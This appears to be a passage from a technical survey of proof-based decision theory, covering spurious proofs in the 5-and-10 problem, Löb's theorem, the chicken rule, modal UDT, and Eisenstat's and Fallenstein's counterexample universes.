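In the second row, if PA proved that the agent leaves the ten, the agent would record 20 for the ten and take it. PA is sound, so it has no such proof. The oracle therefore rejects 20, and the agent continues down its list until it reaches 10. A wrong estimate can survive only if it is too low, because the agent then avoids the action and never makes the premise true. The agent would act on an estimate that is too high and so make it false. The LessWrong page *Spurious Counterfactuals* limits its definition to estimates that are too low and that are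 provable because they fulfil themselves.

An agent can choose the right action even when spurious proofs exist. In the second row, PA proves A = 10, so it also proves every implication that starts from A = 5. The agent records the correct value for the five only because it tries 5 first.

With some natural search orders, the true utilities barely affect the agent's choice. Suppose the agent tries the utilities 0, 1, 2 and so on for every action. The first utility is then 0 for every action, and the tie goes to the highest-numbered action. If that action yields more than 0, it dominates all the others and the agent takes it, even if another would have yielded more. The agent therefore takes the five if the programmer listed it last.

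A programmer who knew the true utilities could put them first, but would then not need the agent. Benson-Tilsen also proves that the only orders guaranteed to work without this knowledge amount to playing chicken with the universe.

### A valid proof from a bad source

Benson-Tilsen's agent does its own searching. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, had already built an agent that receives a proof from another program, checks it, and still makes the wrong choice. He credits Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. His example has a universe U, an agent A and a proof searcher Q, which hands its result to A as the input P:

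```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof that action a yields u
    and any other action yields at most u, return a
    otherwise, decide in some other way
```

Let X be the statement that action 1 yields 5 and that any other action yields at most 5. Q searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it. If X is provable, Q finds a proof, A checks it and returns 1, and U returns 5. X is then true, because action 1 did yield 5 and the claim about other actions has a false premise. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, so Q finds a proof and A takes the action worth 5 instead of the one worth 10.

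A rejects any proof that contains a mistake, but Q's proof contains none. Slepnev concludes that an agent can't safely rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because valid arguments can lead it to choose arbitrary actions. This matters for Dai's version of UDT, which leaves its "mathematical intuition" module unspecified.

In a comment on Slepnev's post, Nesov said the trouble arises because Q ignores the natural proof that action 2 is better and accepts only the spurious one, and because A acts on whatever Q returns. An ordinary search would accept either kind of proof. Another reader asked whether someone could write U to mislead an agent that goes through proofs in order of length, or one that uses an oracle. Slepnev replied that he didn't know. Benson-Tilsen's theorem later partly answered the question about oracles by showing that his kind of agent can fail in a universe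 as simple as the 5-and-10 problem.

A bad searcher can also arise by accident. In Slepnev's example, the searcher favours actions likely to have short proofs, and a long calculation in the universe makes the natural proof longer than the spurious one. If that calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent may take the right action because of a spurious proof.

### Agents that compare and agents that do not

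In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein attributes the problem to the agent comparing actions. An agent that instead accepts any action it can prove yields at least 7 needs only one implication, A = a → U ≥ 7. Taking the action makes the premise true, so soundness guarantees a utility of at least 7. The agent never has to consider what would have happened had it acted differently, so it avoids the 5-and-10 problem. But someone has to choose the threshold, and with a threshold of 3, the agent could justify taking either bill.

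Fallenstein argues that the problem persists for realistic agents, which can rarely prove that an action is the best one possible. Such an agent might have a fallback action and depart from it only if it proves that another action is better. If its fallback is to take the ten, it could prove that taking the ten yields 1 and taking the five yields 5, and so take the five. The claim about the ten is then vacuously true, because the agent doesn't take the ten.

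The agent in *Embedded Agency* takes the ten by default, but takes the five if it finds a proof of "A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 0". A proof of this sentence would lead the agent to take the five, which would make the sentence true. So by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable, and the agent takes the five if it searches for long enough.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a later post, objects that an agent hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement isn't looking for ways to maximise utility, so its failure may not be interesting. *Embedded Agency* concedes that its example cheats slightly by treating the two bills differently. The criticism has some force against this agent and Slepnev's Q, but less against Benson-Tilsen's agent, which searches for the consequences of every action and takes the one with the best result. That agent can fail just because of the order in which it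 tries numbers.

### Whether a competent reasoner would find such a proof

A sound proof system can produce spurious proofs, because soundness only excludes proofs of false statements and the conclusion of a spurious proof is true. If A is an ordinary program that returns 2, a proof system can trace the run and then prove that if A returns 1, the result is 100. A common reaction is that a competent reasoner would never come across such a proof, and one reader argued in the comments on *A model of UDT without proof limits* (Slepnev 2012) that a sound proof system can't produce one.

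Another reader suggested that a long enough search would also find the real proof. This is correct, and it protects the agent in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, which collects all the proofs it can find up to a maximum length and uses the largest utility. If this agent found a spurious proof that the ten yields 0, then with a high enough limit it would also find the proof that the ten yields 10. It would take the ten, and the spurious proof would have relied on a false statement about what the agent does. Since PA is sound, no such spurious proof can exist. The protection depends on collecting proofs and keeping the largest utility, so an agent that stops at the first proof for each action doesn't have it.

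People also point out that a human has no trouble with the choice. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant 2018), Demski replies that a person who knows she will take the ten may well have absurd beliefs about what would happen if she took the five. She might imagine that she would have to be blind to do it. Such beliefs do no harm, because she takes the ten anyway. A formal agent can instead know that it will take the five and have absurd beliefs about taking the ten. Demski accepts that this is unlikely to happen to a human, but thinks it happens more easily to formal reasoners that treat themselves as part of the world, without a built-in division between the two.

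Such a division would be easy to add in this case. Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent could compute what U would return if another program replaced A, such as one that always returns 10. That would give the right value for each bill. He studies proofs about A itself because he wants to understand agents that can recognise their own copies by deduction, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy.

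Uncertainty about whether the agent faces the problem doesn't necessarily help either. *Embedded Agency* considers an agent that is only 95% certain it faces a 5-and-10 problem, and notes that the usual argument can still work within that 95%.

The objection is right that spurious proofs aren't inevitable. Completing the two marked steps in PA requires information about the search order, and with some orders the agent takes the ten. But skill at deduction doesn't protect the agent, because every step of the bad argument is valid. Even an agent with a perfect oracle takes the five or the ten depending on which numbers its programmer told it to try first.

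## The chicken rule

The agents in the previous section took the five because PA proved that they wouldn't take the ten. Nesov proposed excluding such proofs with a clause that makes the agent take any action PA proves it won't take. Any such proof would then have a false conclusion, so if PA is sound, it contains no such proofs, and no spurious proofs about the agent's actions either.

In a comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov recalls that by April he had stated the rule explicitly as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He and others were then discussing agents without oracles on a decision theory mailing list. When Slepnev later devised a thought experiment with an oracle, Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much nicer result there. Slepnev published the two together and confirmed Nesov's account.

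### The algorithm and its two lemmas

The agent has a provability oracle for PA and goes through three steps:

1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that PA proves A = a → U = u. If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

In Newcomb's problem this agent takes one box, provided that PA is sound. Slepnev's proof has two lemmas.

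**Lemma 1.** PA proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000. Both implications follow from the code of U.

**Lemma 2.** PA proves no utility for either action other than the one in Lemma 1. Suppose it proved A = 1 → U = 42. By Lemma 1, it also proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000. U returns only one number, so PA would prove A ≠ 1. The agent would find this proof in step 1 and return 1, so PA would have proved a false statement. The same argument works for action 2.

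Step 1 therefore finds nothing, step 2 finds the two correct utilities, and step 3 returns 1. The search order no longer matters, because each action has only one utility to find. The proof also works for the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy.

Proving that the agent takes one box doesn't make the rule force it to take both, as one reader thought it would. The proof does imply that the agent doesn't take both, but the rule only concerns proofs in PA, and this proof can't be carried out in PA. It relies on Lemma 2, which is a claim about what PA does not prove, and PA can't prove any claim of that kind. The proof needs a stronger theory, such as the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), which prove that PA is sound. An agent that searched for proofs in ZFC would also take one box, but showing this requires assuming that ZFC is sound.

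The rule also blocks the bad argument in the 5-and-10 problem. A proof of A = 5 gives a proof of A ≠ 10, and the rule then makes the agent take the ten unless PA is inconsistent. The chain of worlds shows this result for an agent whose step 1 checks the five first.

| World | PA proves A ≠ 5? | PA proves A ≠ 10? | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | five, by the rule |
| 1 | no | yes | ten, by the rule |
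| 2 and higher | no | no | ten, by comparison |

At world 0 every boxed sentence holds, so the first check succeeds. Only world 0 is accessible from world 1, and the agent leaves the ten there, so the second check succeeds. From world 2 upwards, the agent has taken each bill at some lower world, so both checks fail. Each bill has only its true value at those lower worlds, so the agent compares 5 with 10 and takes the ten, as the last column shows.

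Nesov saw a further benefit in the rule, since it gives the agent a consistent theory of what follows from each action. PA doesn't prove A ≠ a, so PA remains consistent with A = a added as an axiom. He soon found this less interesting than he had hoped. One could get similar theories by replacing A with an equivalent program that PA can't analyse. But that requires finding every place where U depends on A, and an agent that could do this would already have solved the problem the theories were meant to help with.

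### Attempts to do without the rule

Another reader suggested removing step 1 and excluding from step 3 any action that PA proves the agent won't take. Nesov objected that PA's proofs would then determine the decision. If PA proves A = 5, taking the five is the only action left, and the agent takes it whatever the ten is worth. He called this fatalist, because the agent asks what the laws of nature make it do instead of what it should do.

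Löb's theorem shows that the agent actually fails in this way. The agent needs a fallback in case PA proves, for every action, that the agent doesn't take it. Suppose the fallback is the five. If PA proves A = 5, it also proves A ≠ 10, so the agent takes the five, either as the only remaining option or as the fallback. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves A = 5. If the fallback were the ten, PA would prove A = 10 in the same way, so the agent takes its fallback whichever action that is.

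Lower bounds don't remove the need for the rule either. Suppose an agent looks at all theorems of the form A = a → U ≥ u and takes the action with the highest u, or returns an error if there is no highest u. If PA proves that the agent returns an error, then PA proves that the agent takes no action, so it proves A = a → U ≥ u for every action and every u. There is then no highest u, and the agent returns an error. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent returns an error, so the agent returns an error in every universe.

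One could also try to recognise spurious proofs by their length, rejecting an implication if PA has a shorter proof that its premise is false. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev replies that he could defeat such a test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer. Whether the agent chose correctly would then depend on details of how the system lists its proofs.

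### Why the rule is hard to avoid

Benson-Tilsen gives a more general reason to think that the rule is necessary. His agent has no chicken clause, but a suitable search order for each action has the same effect. Suppose that for every action the agent first looks for a PA proof that the action yields ∞, a symbol that counts as higher than any real utility. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, it would also prove, vacuously, that the action yields ∞, and the agent would record ∞ for it. The agent would then take an action with ∞ recorded, and PA would have proved the false statement that this action yields ∞. So if PA is sound, the agent never records ∞, and it finds only the correct utilities.

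His corollary is that if the agent doesn't know the utilities in advance, only such an order guarantees the best result. Suppose that utilities have no upper limit and the agent first tries 7 for action a and 50 for action b. In a universe where a yields 1,000 and b yields 8, b dominates a, because 8 and 50 are both greater than 7. The agent therefore takes b and gets 8. A similar universe exists for any finite starting value.

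This result covers only agents that record the first utility they find. He later proved a uniqueness theorem for a much larger class of agents, those that learn about the universe only through a *consequences oracle*. The agent asks about an action a and a utility u, and the oracle answers yes if PA proves A = a → U = u, and no otherwise. The agent can use the answers in any way, as long as it returns some action for every possible pattern of answers.

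The theorem also assumes that the universe is *transparent*, which means that for each action PA proves at least one implication of this form. The oracle therefore confirms at least one utility for each action. If it confirms more than one, PA proves that the agent doesn't take the action, and the oracle confirms every utility. This lets an agent recognise a provably untaken action from the oracle's answers alone.

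Suppose the agent has two actions, a and b, and the payoff depends only on which one it takes, with x for a and y for b. Suppose also that the oracle answers yes to every question. The agent still has to return an action, which we can call a.

Now suppose that the oracle confirms only x for a, but every utility for b. An agent that doesn't play chicken with b returns a here too. PA can then reason as follows:

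1. If PA proves A ≠ b, the oracle confirms every utility for b.
2. For a, the oracle confirms either every utility or only x.
3. The agent returns a in both cases, so A ≠ b.

PA has now proved that if A ≠ b is provable, then A ≠ b. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ≠ b, so the agent takes a. This argument does not depend on the value of y, so the agent takes a even when y is greater than x and b would be better. With x = 5 and y = 10, this is the 5-and-10 problem.

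To be optimal in all these universes, the agent must return b when the oracle confirms only x for a but everything for b, which means it must return b when PA proves that it doesn't. We still need to show that such an agent can compare the true payoffs.

- The oracle can't confirm every utility for a. PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, all the answers are yes and the agent returns a. A proof of A ≠ a would therefore give a proof of PA's consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.
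- The oracle can't confirm every utility for b either. The agent would then return b, and PA would have proved the false statement A ≠ b.

The oracle therefore confirms only x for a and only y for b, and an optimal agent returns whichever action has the higher utility. Slepnev published this algorithm.

The theorem extends this to any finite number of actions. An optimal agent has to check the actions one at a time and take any that PA proves it won't take. The utilities of the actions already checked may determine which one it checks next. If PA has no such proof for any action, the agent takes the action with the highest provable utility.

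The theorem shows that the rule is necessary for agents that evaluate actions through implications about their own output. It doesn't cover an agent that reads the code of U and runs it with a different program in place of A. The restriction to a consequences oracle is meant to model an agent that receives only the expected utility of each action. The theorem also leaves open whether an agent could be optimal if it failed to halt on some patterns of answers that never occur.

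### How modal UDT plays chicken implicitly

Modal UDT is the version of the theory that Slepnev formulated in provability logic. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it goes through the actions in a fixed order. It takes the first action for which PA proves that the action leads to that outcome. If it finds no such proof, it takes a default action.

This definition doesn't mention the chicken rule. In the comments on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev notes its absence and says he can't remember why they needed it. Demski replies that the definition still contains the rule implicitly. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent looks for proofs about the best outcome first, so it will want to take that action.

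Fallenstein explains that the 2011 agent looked for only one utility per action. It can stop at a low utility before it finds a higher one, so it needs a separate clause to play chicken. Fallenstein credits Will Sawin with pointing out that an agent could play chicken implicitly.

The implicit rule allows some spurious proofs that the explicit rule excludes. Suppose the possible outcomes are 10 and 5, and modal UDT considers the ten-dollar bill first. The agent first checks whether PA proves A = 10 → U = 10. It does, so the agent takes the ten, and PA can prove this. PA therefore proves A ≠ 5, which gives the spurious implication A = 5 → U = 10. This does no harm, because the agent is already getting the best outcome.

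Fallenstein states the general result that modal UDT either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action, it also proves that taking that action leads to the best outcome. The agent's search then ends while it is still considering the best outcome, and it takes an action that PA proves leads to it. Since PA is sound, the agent gets that outcome.

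The order of the actions can affect which spurious proofs exist without affecting the result. If modal UDT considers the five-dollar bill first, it takes the five at world 0 and the ten at every higher world. PA then proves neither A ≠ 5 nor A ≠ 10, so no spurious proofs exist. If the programmer puts an unattainable outcome, such as 20, at the top of the list, Fallenstein's result implies that the agent finds no spurious proofs in either order, because it can never get 20. The unattainable outcome plays the same role as ∞ in Benson-Tilsen's search order.

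### What the agent gives up

Benson-Tilsen is not wholly satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. An agent with the explicit clause can't prove in PA which action it will take, since its program would make the conclusion of any such proof false.

The best reply comes from his own results, which he regards as some small evidence that this sacrifice may be unavoidable for logically omniscient agents, which know everything that follows from their beliefs. He takes this as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about what follows from their beliefs. The sacrifice is also limited, because someone who reasons in a stronger theory can still predict the agent, and if PA is sound, the agent never takes an action because of the rule.

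He also asks whether an agent would delete the clause from its own code if it could, and leaves the question open. The clause never takes effect if PA is sound, but its presence changes what PA can prove about the agent. Without it, the agent may be open to the argument that makes it take the five.

An agent that trusts only PA might still prefer to delete the clause. Suppose it has to approve a design for a second agent, which will face the 5-and-10 problem. PA can't prove that a design with the explicit clause takes the ten, because that design takes the five at world 0. But PA can prove that some designs without the clause take the ten, such as one that tries 5 first for the five and 20 first for the ten. If the first agent requires a proof of success, it has to reject the clause. To see that the design with the clause also works, it would have to trust that PA is sound, which PA can't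 prove.

### Universes with other provers

The 2011 agent gives up if PA doesn't prove a utility for every action. Slepnev said in the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that it is easy to write a universe where this happens. He hoped the remaining universes roughly match the informal idea of a "fair" problem, in which the result depends only on what the agent does, but he had no strong argument for this. A reader proposed assigning a utility of 0 to any action whose utility PA can't prove. Slepnev agreed that such an agent would run, but was uncomfortable calling it optimal.

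Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the big box exactly when PA proves that the agent takes one box. To work out what an action yields, the agent has to know whether such a proof exists, but PA can't prove that there isn't one. Modal UDT therefore finds no provable outcome for either action and takes the default action its programmer chose.

The problem is worse when several agents have oracles. An agent can't prove in PA that another agent's oracle won't answer yes to every question, because that would amount to proving PA consistent. Even a trivial difference between two agents can then prevent them from cooperating.

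Two agents both use the three-step algorithm and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. They differ only in step 1, where one checks "defect" first and the other checks "cooperate" first. The chain of worlds shows that this order matters, even though neither check ever succeeds if PA is sound.

| World | Agent that checks "defect" first | Agent that checks "cooperate" first | Payoffs |
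|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | defects, by the rule | cooperates, by the rule | 3 and 0 |
| 1 | cooperates, by the rule | defects, by the rule | 0 and 3 |
| 2 | defects, by comparison | defects, by comparison | 1 and 1 |
| 3 and higher | gives up | gives up | none |

At the worlds below world 2, each agent receives 3 whenever it defects and 0 whenever it cooperates, so both defect at world 2. At world 3, defecting has yielded 3 at one lower world and 1 at another, so PA proves no single utility for defecting, and step 2 fails. The same is true at every higher world, so in reality both agents give up.

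If both agents check "defect" first, they both defect at world 0 and both cooperate at world 1. From world 2 upwards, they compare 1 with 2 and cooperate. The agents therefore need to agree about a step that never affects what either does alone.

Changing how the agents check their actions doesn't solve this. Each agent could instead go through the theorems of PA in some order and take the first action that a theorem rules out. If the two agents used different orders, the same problem could return.

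Slepnev responds that he claimed success only for identical agents and has no good solution for the other cases. This is a fair defence of his proof, but reasoning by proof was supposed to let an agent recognise other programs that act as it does. These two programs would behave identically in any transparent universe where either was the only agent, yet neither can rely on the other to act as it does.

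### Proofs about something other than the action

Chris Leong raises a different objection in *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and never at any other time. From scans of the agent's brain, one might prove that it will picture 5, without first proving anything about its choice. One might also prove that if it chooses 10, it will picture 10. If it chooses 10, then, it pictures both numbers, which is a contradiction, and any utility can be proved from that. Leong argues that the chicken rule doesn't prevent this, because the proof is about something correlated with the action, not the action itself.

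A reader replied that picturing the number seemed to be a mental quirk rather than something fundamental. But Leong's other example doesn't depend on such a quirk, because it replaces the picture with a perfect predictor. If one can prove from the predictor's workings that it will predict 5, and also that it would predict 10 if the agent chose 10, the same contradiction follows.

The objection doesn't work against an agent with a provability oracle. Suppose PA proves both of Leong's premises about this agent, that it pictures only 5 and that it pictures 10 if A = 10. PA then also proves A ≠ 10. The oracle reports that such a proof exists, whether or not anyone has written it down and whatever facts it starts from. Under the chicken rule, the agent then takes the ten, so PA has proved something false. If PA is sound, it therefore can't prove both premises.

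His examples are more of a threat to agents with limited proof searches, which might find the two premises and a spurious implication that follows from them before finding the proof of A ≠ 10. The rule could also fail if the agent checked for that proof in PA alone but used PA together with the brain scans to work out utilities, so the agent has to use the same theory for both.

Leong complains more generally that the rule is a hack, because it removes one contradiction that an agent should avoid but doesn't define how to construct counterfactuals. The reply about oracles doesn't answer this criticism. The rule ensures that PA is consistent with the agent taking each action, but it doesn't ensure that what follows from an untaken action is what that action would really cause. In the 5-and-10 table, for example, the only world where the agent takes the five is one where PA is "inconsistent".

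## What is true in the worlds where the agent acts otherwise

In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent takes the five only in a world where PA is "inconsistent". This does no harm, because the five is still worth 5 there. But a universe can also be defined so that its payoffs are different in such worlds, and the agent then rejects an action because of a consequence the action wouldn't have.

### Models of PA as possible worlds

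Philosophers usually analyse "what would happen if" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. To work out what would happen if someone took the train, we consider the worlds where she takes it and everything else is as similar as possible to the actual world. This method doesn't help with a fixed program like A, because A's output is an arithmetical fact, and arithmetic is the same in every ordinary possible world.

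Fallenstein suggests that proof-based UDT avoids this problem by using models of PA as "impossible possible worlds". False sentences, including "A = a", can hold in a non-standard model. The agent concludes that action a leads to utility u exactly when U = u in every model where A = a. The chicken rule ensures that there is at least one model where A = a. If U differs between these models, the agent finds no utility for a.

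The agent considers every model in which it takes the action, however much that model otherwise differs from the ordinary numbers, whereas the philosophers' analysis requires the worlds considered to be similar to the actual one.

### How the agent comes to take an action it doesn't take

The agent has the same code in every model. Only the oracle's answers can differ, because a non-standard model can contain "proofs" that don't really exist.

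Suppose PA proves a utility for each action. These proofs are real, so they exist in every model. An extra "proof" could only affect the comparison in step 3 by giving some action a a second utility. But U returns only one number, so proofs of two different utilities for a would yield a proof of A ≠ a, and the agent would already have acted in step 1. So in any model where the agent gets past step 1, it compares the same utilities as in reality and takes the same action.

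The agent can take a different action only in step 1, which returns a only if A ≠ a is provable. So if the agent doesn't really take a, the only models where it takes a are those where PA "proves" that it doesn't take a.

The argument requires every action to have a provable utility. If some action lacks one, the agent can also choose, by comparison, an action it doesn't take in reality. For example, when two agents that run their checks in different orders play the Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect by comparison at world 2, although in reality both give up.

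### What else is true in those models

Let a be the action that the agent checks first in step 1. Eisenstat, another researcher who has written about logical counterfactuals, gives an argument that A ≠ a is provable only if PA is inconsistent:

1. Suppose PA proves A ≠ a.
2. PA can check this proof, so PA also proves □(A ≠ a).
3. It follows from the agent's code that if □(A ≠ a), the first check succeeds and the agent returns a. So PA proves A = a.
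4. PA has now proved both A ≠ a and A = a, which is a contradiction.

This reasoning can be formalised in PA, so □(A ≠ a) → □⊥ holds in every model of PA. If the agent doesn't actually take a, then every model in which the agent takes a also satisfies □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent.

A comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* contains the same derivation, and its writer expected the proof to carry over to the action checked second. A reader who tried this could only prove something weaker. Let b be the action checked second. The weaker result follows from the agent's definition:

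1. Suppose PA proves A ≠ b.
2. PA then also proves □(A ≠ b).
3. It follows from the agent's code that if □(A ≠ b), the agent returns a if □(A ≠ a), and b otherwise.
4. PA proves that the agent doesn't return b, so PA proves □(A ≠ a).
5. By the result for a, PA proves □⊥.

The last line is □□⊥, so PA proves its own inconsistency. But □⊥ must be false in any model where the agent returns b in step 1. If □⊥ were true, every sentence would be provable, including A ≠ a, and the agent would have returned a before it got to b. The model therefore satisfies □□⊥ but not □⊥. In this model PA is consistent but unsound, because it proves the false statement that it is inconsistent.

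In this model, PA is consistent, but the agent still doesn't get past step 1. Consistency prevents the first check from succeeding, but not the second.

The reader's proof covered only agents with two actions, and the reader didn't know how to extend it, but the chain of worlds gives the answer for any number of actions. At world 0 every check succeeds, so the agent takes the first action on its list. World 1 sees only world 0, where the agent took the first action, so the first check fails and the second succeeds. One more check fails at each higher world up to world n, so an agent with n actions takes the k-th action at world k − 1, and no check succeeds from world n upwards. This pattern is the same in every universe, because step 1 doesn't use utilities.

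If every action has a provable utility, the agent's choice depends only on those first n worlds. Each action occurs at one of them, and its provable utility must equal what U returns there. An action the agent doesn't actually take occurs at no other world on the chain.

This is the logical form of the spurious correlation in the damage example, where 98.9% of the agents who took action 1 were damaged. If the agent doesn't in fact take the action it checks first, PA is inconsistent in every model where it does. In both cases the background condition makes the agent take the action, and the action has no effect on the condition. The link to damage came from the facts of the agent's situation, whereas the link to inconsistency comes from the order of a list in the agent's code.

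### Why the standard problems come out right

The odd worlds don't cause errors in Newcomb's problem, because they don't affect ordinary sums. Even in a model where PA is inconsistent, 1,000 plus 1,000,000 is 1,001,000, and U pays according to its code. The prediction still matches the action, because both calls run the same program with the same oracle.

Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, shows that this holds for a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of an agent. The agents are formulas of arithmetic instead of programs with an oracle, and they check "defect" first. To prove in PA that the copies act alike, Nisan considers three cases:

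- If PA is inconsistent, both copies defect.
- If PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, both cooperate.
- Otherwise, both get past the chicken rule, and a separate argument shows that they still act alike.

The copies act alike in every case, so each can prove that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are the only possible results, and both cooperate.

Nisan's definition treats the two actions differently. In the comments, Slepnev says that in a properly symmetric agent, swapping the actions should affect only the chicken stage. Another reader warns that if the actions swap roles in the universe but not in the agent, the agent might not change its choice as it should. Nisan later proved that the agent also chooses correctly in the swapped game, so for this problem at least, the order of the actions on the agent's list doesn't matter.

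### A universe that pays only if PA is consistent

Eisenstat's universe comes from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where its purpose is to refute a proposal for judging counterfactuals by the length of their proofs. It is a variant of the 5-and-10 problem:

```
U():
    if A() = 2, return 5
    if PA is consistent, return 10
    otherwise, return 0
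```

PA is consistent, so action 1 is worth 10 and action 2 is worth 5. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove from the code of U alone that action 1 is worth 10.

Eisenstat uses a simple agent without a chicken rule. It takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. The agent ends up taking action 2 and getting 5, and PA proves that if it takes action 1, it gets 0.

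The three-step agent with an explicit chicken rule can do better, but only if it runs its checks in one particular order. The table shows what happens in each world, calculated from the definitions of the agent and the universe.

| World | Is PA consistent? | Agent that checks action 1 first | Agent that checks action 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | action 1 by the rule, gets 0 | action 2 by the rule, gets 5 |
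| 1 | yes | action 2 by the rule, gets 5 | action 1 by the rule, gets 10 |
| 2 | yes | action 2 by comparison, gets 5 | action 1 by comparison, gets 10 |
| 3 | yes | action 2 by comparison, gets 5 | action 1 by comparison, gets 10 |

Nothing changes above world 3, so in reality the agent that checks action 1 first takes action 2 and gets 5, and the agent that checks action 2 first takes action 1 and gets 10.

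For the agent that checks action 1 first, PA proves A = 1 → U = 0. To see why, suppose PA proves that this agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent. PA then proves that action 1 yields 0, so if the agent reached step 3, it would compare 0 with 5 and take action 2. The agent could therefore take action 1 only in step 1, which requires PA to be inconsistent. PA can formalise this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent, and hence that action 1 yields 0.

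This isn't a spurious proof in the earlier sense, because it doesn't show that the agent avoids action 1. PA doesn't prove that, and the agent does take action 1 at world 0. The implication is true in every model and its premise is true in some of them, so the chicken rule has worked as designed, but the agent still loses 5.

For the agent that checks action 2 first, PA proves A = 1 → U = 10 much more directly. If PA were inconsistent, the first check would succeed and the agent would take action 2. So if the agent takes action 1, PA is consistent, and U returns 10.

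The second agent has the correct utility for action 1, but its reasoning is no better than the other agent's. It treats taking action 1 as a sign that PA is consistent, and the other treats it as a sign that PA is inconsistent, but PA's consistency doesn't depend on what either agent does. One of them gets 10 only because its list happens to link action 1 to the condition that U rewards.

Eisenstat traces the error in his own example to a step that reasons from effect to cause. The proof assumes that the agent takes action 1 and infers that its search for a proof must have succeeded. This inference is logically valid, but the search causes the action. Someone who asks what would happen if the agent took action 1 wants to know what would result from the action, and the action doesn't affect whether PA is consistent.

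### How much the order of checks matters

The order in which the agent checks its actions can affect its choice, even though no check succeeds in reality, because the agent's estimates come from models where checks do succeed. This contradicts a reply to a reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, who asked what the agent would return if PA proved both A ≠ 1 and A ≠ 2. The reply was that the agent would return whichever action it checked first, and that the order doesn't matter because this can happen only if the theory is unsound.

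Eisenstat's universe also meets the condition that Benson-Tilsen calls transparency, since PA proves a utility for each action of either agent. Transparency alone therefore doesn't guarantee that two agents that differ only in the order of their checks will act alike, even when each is alone in its universe. The guarantee also requires PA to prove the same utilities for both agents, as it does in the 5-and-10 problem, where the utilities follow from the code of U whatever the agent's code is.

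The problem can occur without the explicit rule. Modal UDT, which goes through outcomes from best to worst, gets 5 in Eisenstat's universe if it considers action 1 before action 2, and 10 if it considers action 2 before action 1. Its search for a proof of the best outcome has the same effect as the explicit checks at worlds 0 and 1.

Always checking the risky action last doesn't fix this. Suppose U is 10 for action 1 unless PA proves its own inconsistency, in which case it is 0, while U is still 5 for action 2. PA is sound, so it doesn't prove its own inconsistency, and action 1 is again worth 10. But that condition, □□⊥, holds at both world 0 and world 1. Whichever action the agent checks first, the rule makes it take action 1 at one of these worlds, where action 1 is worth 0. The agent then compares 0 with 5 and takes action 2, so it gets 5 instead of 10 in either order.

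The example also weakens a claim Slepnev made for his agent. He wrote that the model has a good notion of optimality relative to the agent's formal system, because the agent returns whatever action the system proves optimal, if there is one. He added that this notion matches our intuitions. Both agents in the table are optimal in this sense, because each takes the action for which PA proves the highest utility. Yet one gets twice as much as the other in the same universe. The notion matches intuition only when PA proves the right utility for the actions the agent doesn't take.

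### Whether the agent's answer is really wrong

The universe is fair in the sense that the result depends only on what the agent does, even though the universe's code mentions the consistency of the agent's own theory, PA. PA's consistency is a fixed fact, so the condition is always met. Any agent that takes action 1 gets 10 and any that takes action 2 gets 5, as in the ordinary problem. In the comments under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev uses "fair" in a different sense, for problems where the intended implications have easy proofs. By that standard the universe is unfair to the agent that checks action 1 first, because PA can't prove A = 1 → U = 10 for that agent.

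A better defence is that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. People who accept that PA is consistent can say that action 1 would yield 10. An agent that reasons in PA doesn't know that PA is consistent, so perhaps we shouldn't expect it to agree.

This would explain an agent that had no definite estimate for action 1, or one that gave some probability to 10 and some to 0. Eisenstat allows that our own beliefs about the case might be best described in the second way. He finds it surprising that an account of counterfactuals would be certain of 0, the less intuitive value. The table gives a further reason to reject the defence. Both agents reason in PA and neither can prove that PA is consistent, yet one is certain that action 1 yields 0 and the other is certain that it yields 10. Their shared ignorance can't explain why they disagree.

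## Fallenstein's problem, in which the best action looks worst

In Eisenstat's universe, an agent's payoff depends on the order in which it checks its actions. Fallenstein had already devised a universe where proof-based agents get the lower payoff in either order. In it, the payoff for action 1 depends on whether PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, and such a proof also triggers the chicken rule.

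### The universe

Action 2 always gives the middle outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. With payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, the program is:

```
U():
    if A() = 2, return 5
    if PA proves A() ≠ 1, return 0
    otherwise, return 10
```

In provability logic, let a₁ and a₂ mean that the agent takes action 1 or action 2, and let P₁, P₂ and P₃ mean that it gets the best, middle or worst outcome. The definitions are:

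- P₁ is a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁
- P₂ is a₂
- P₃ is a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

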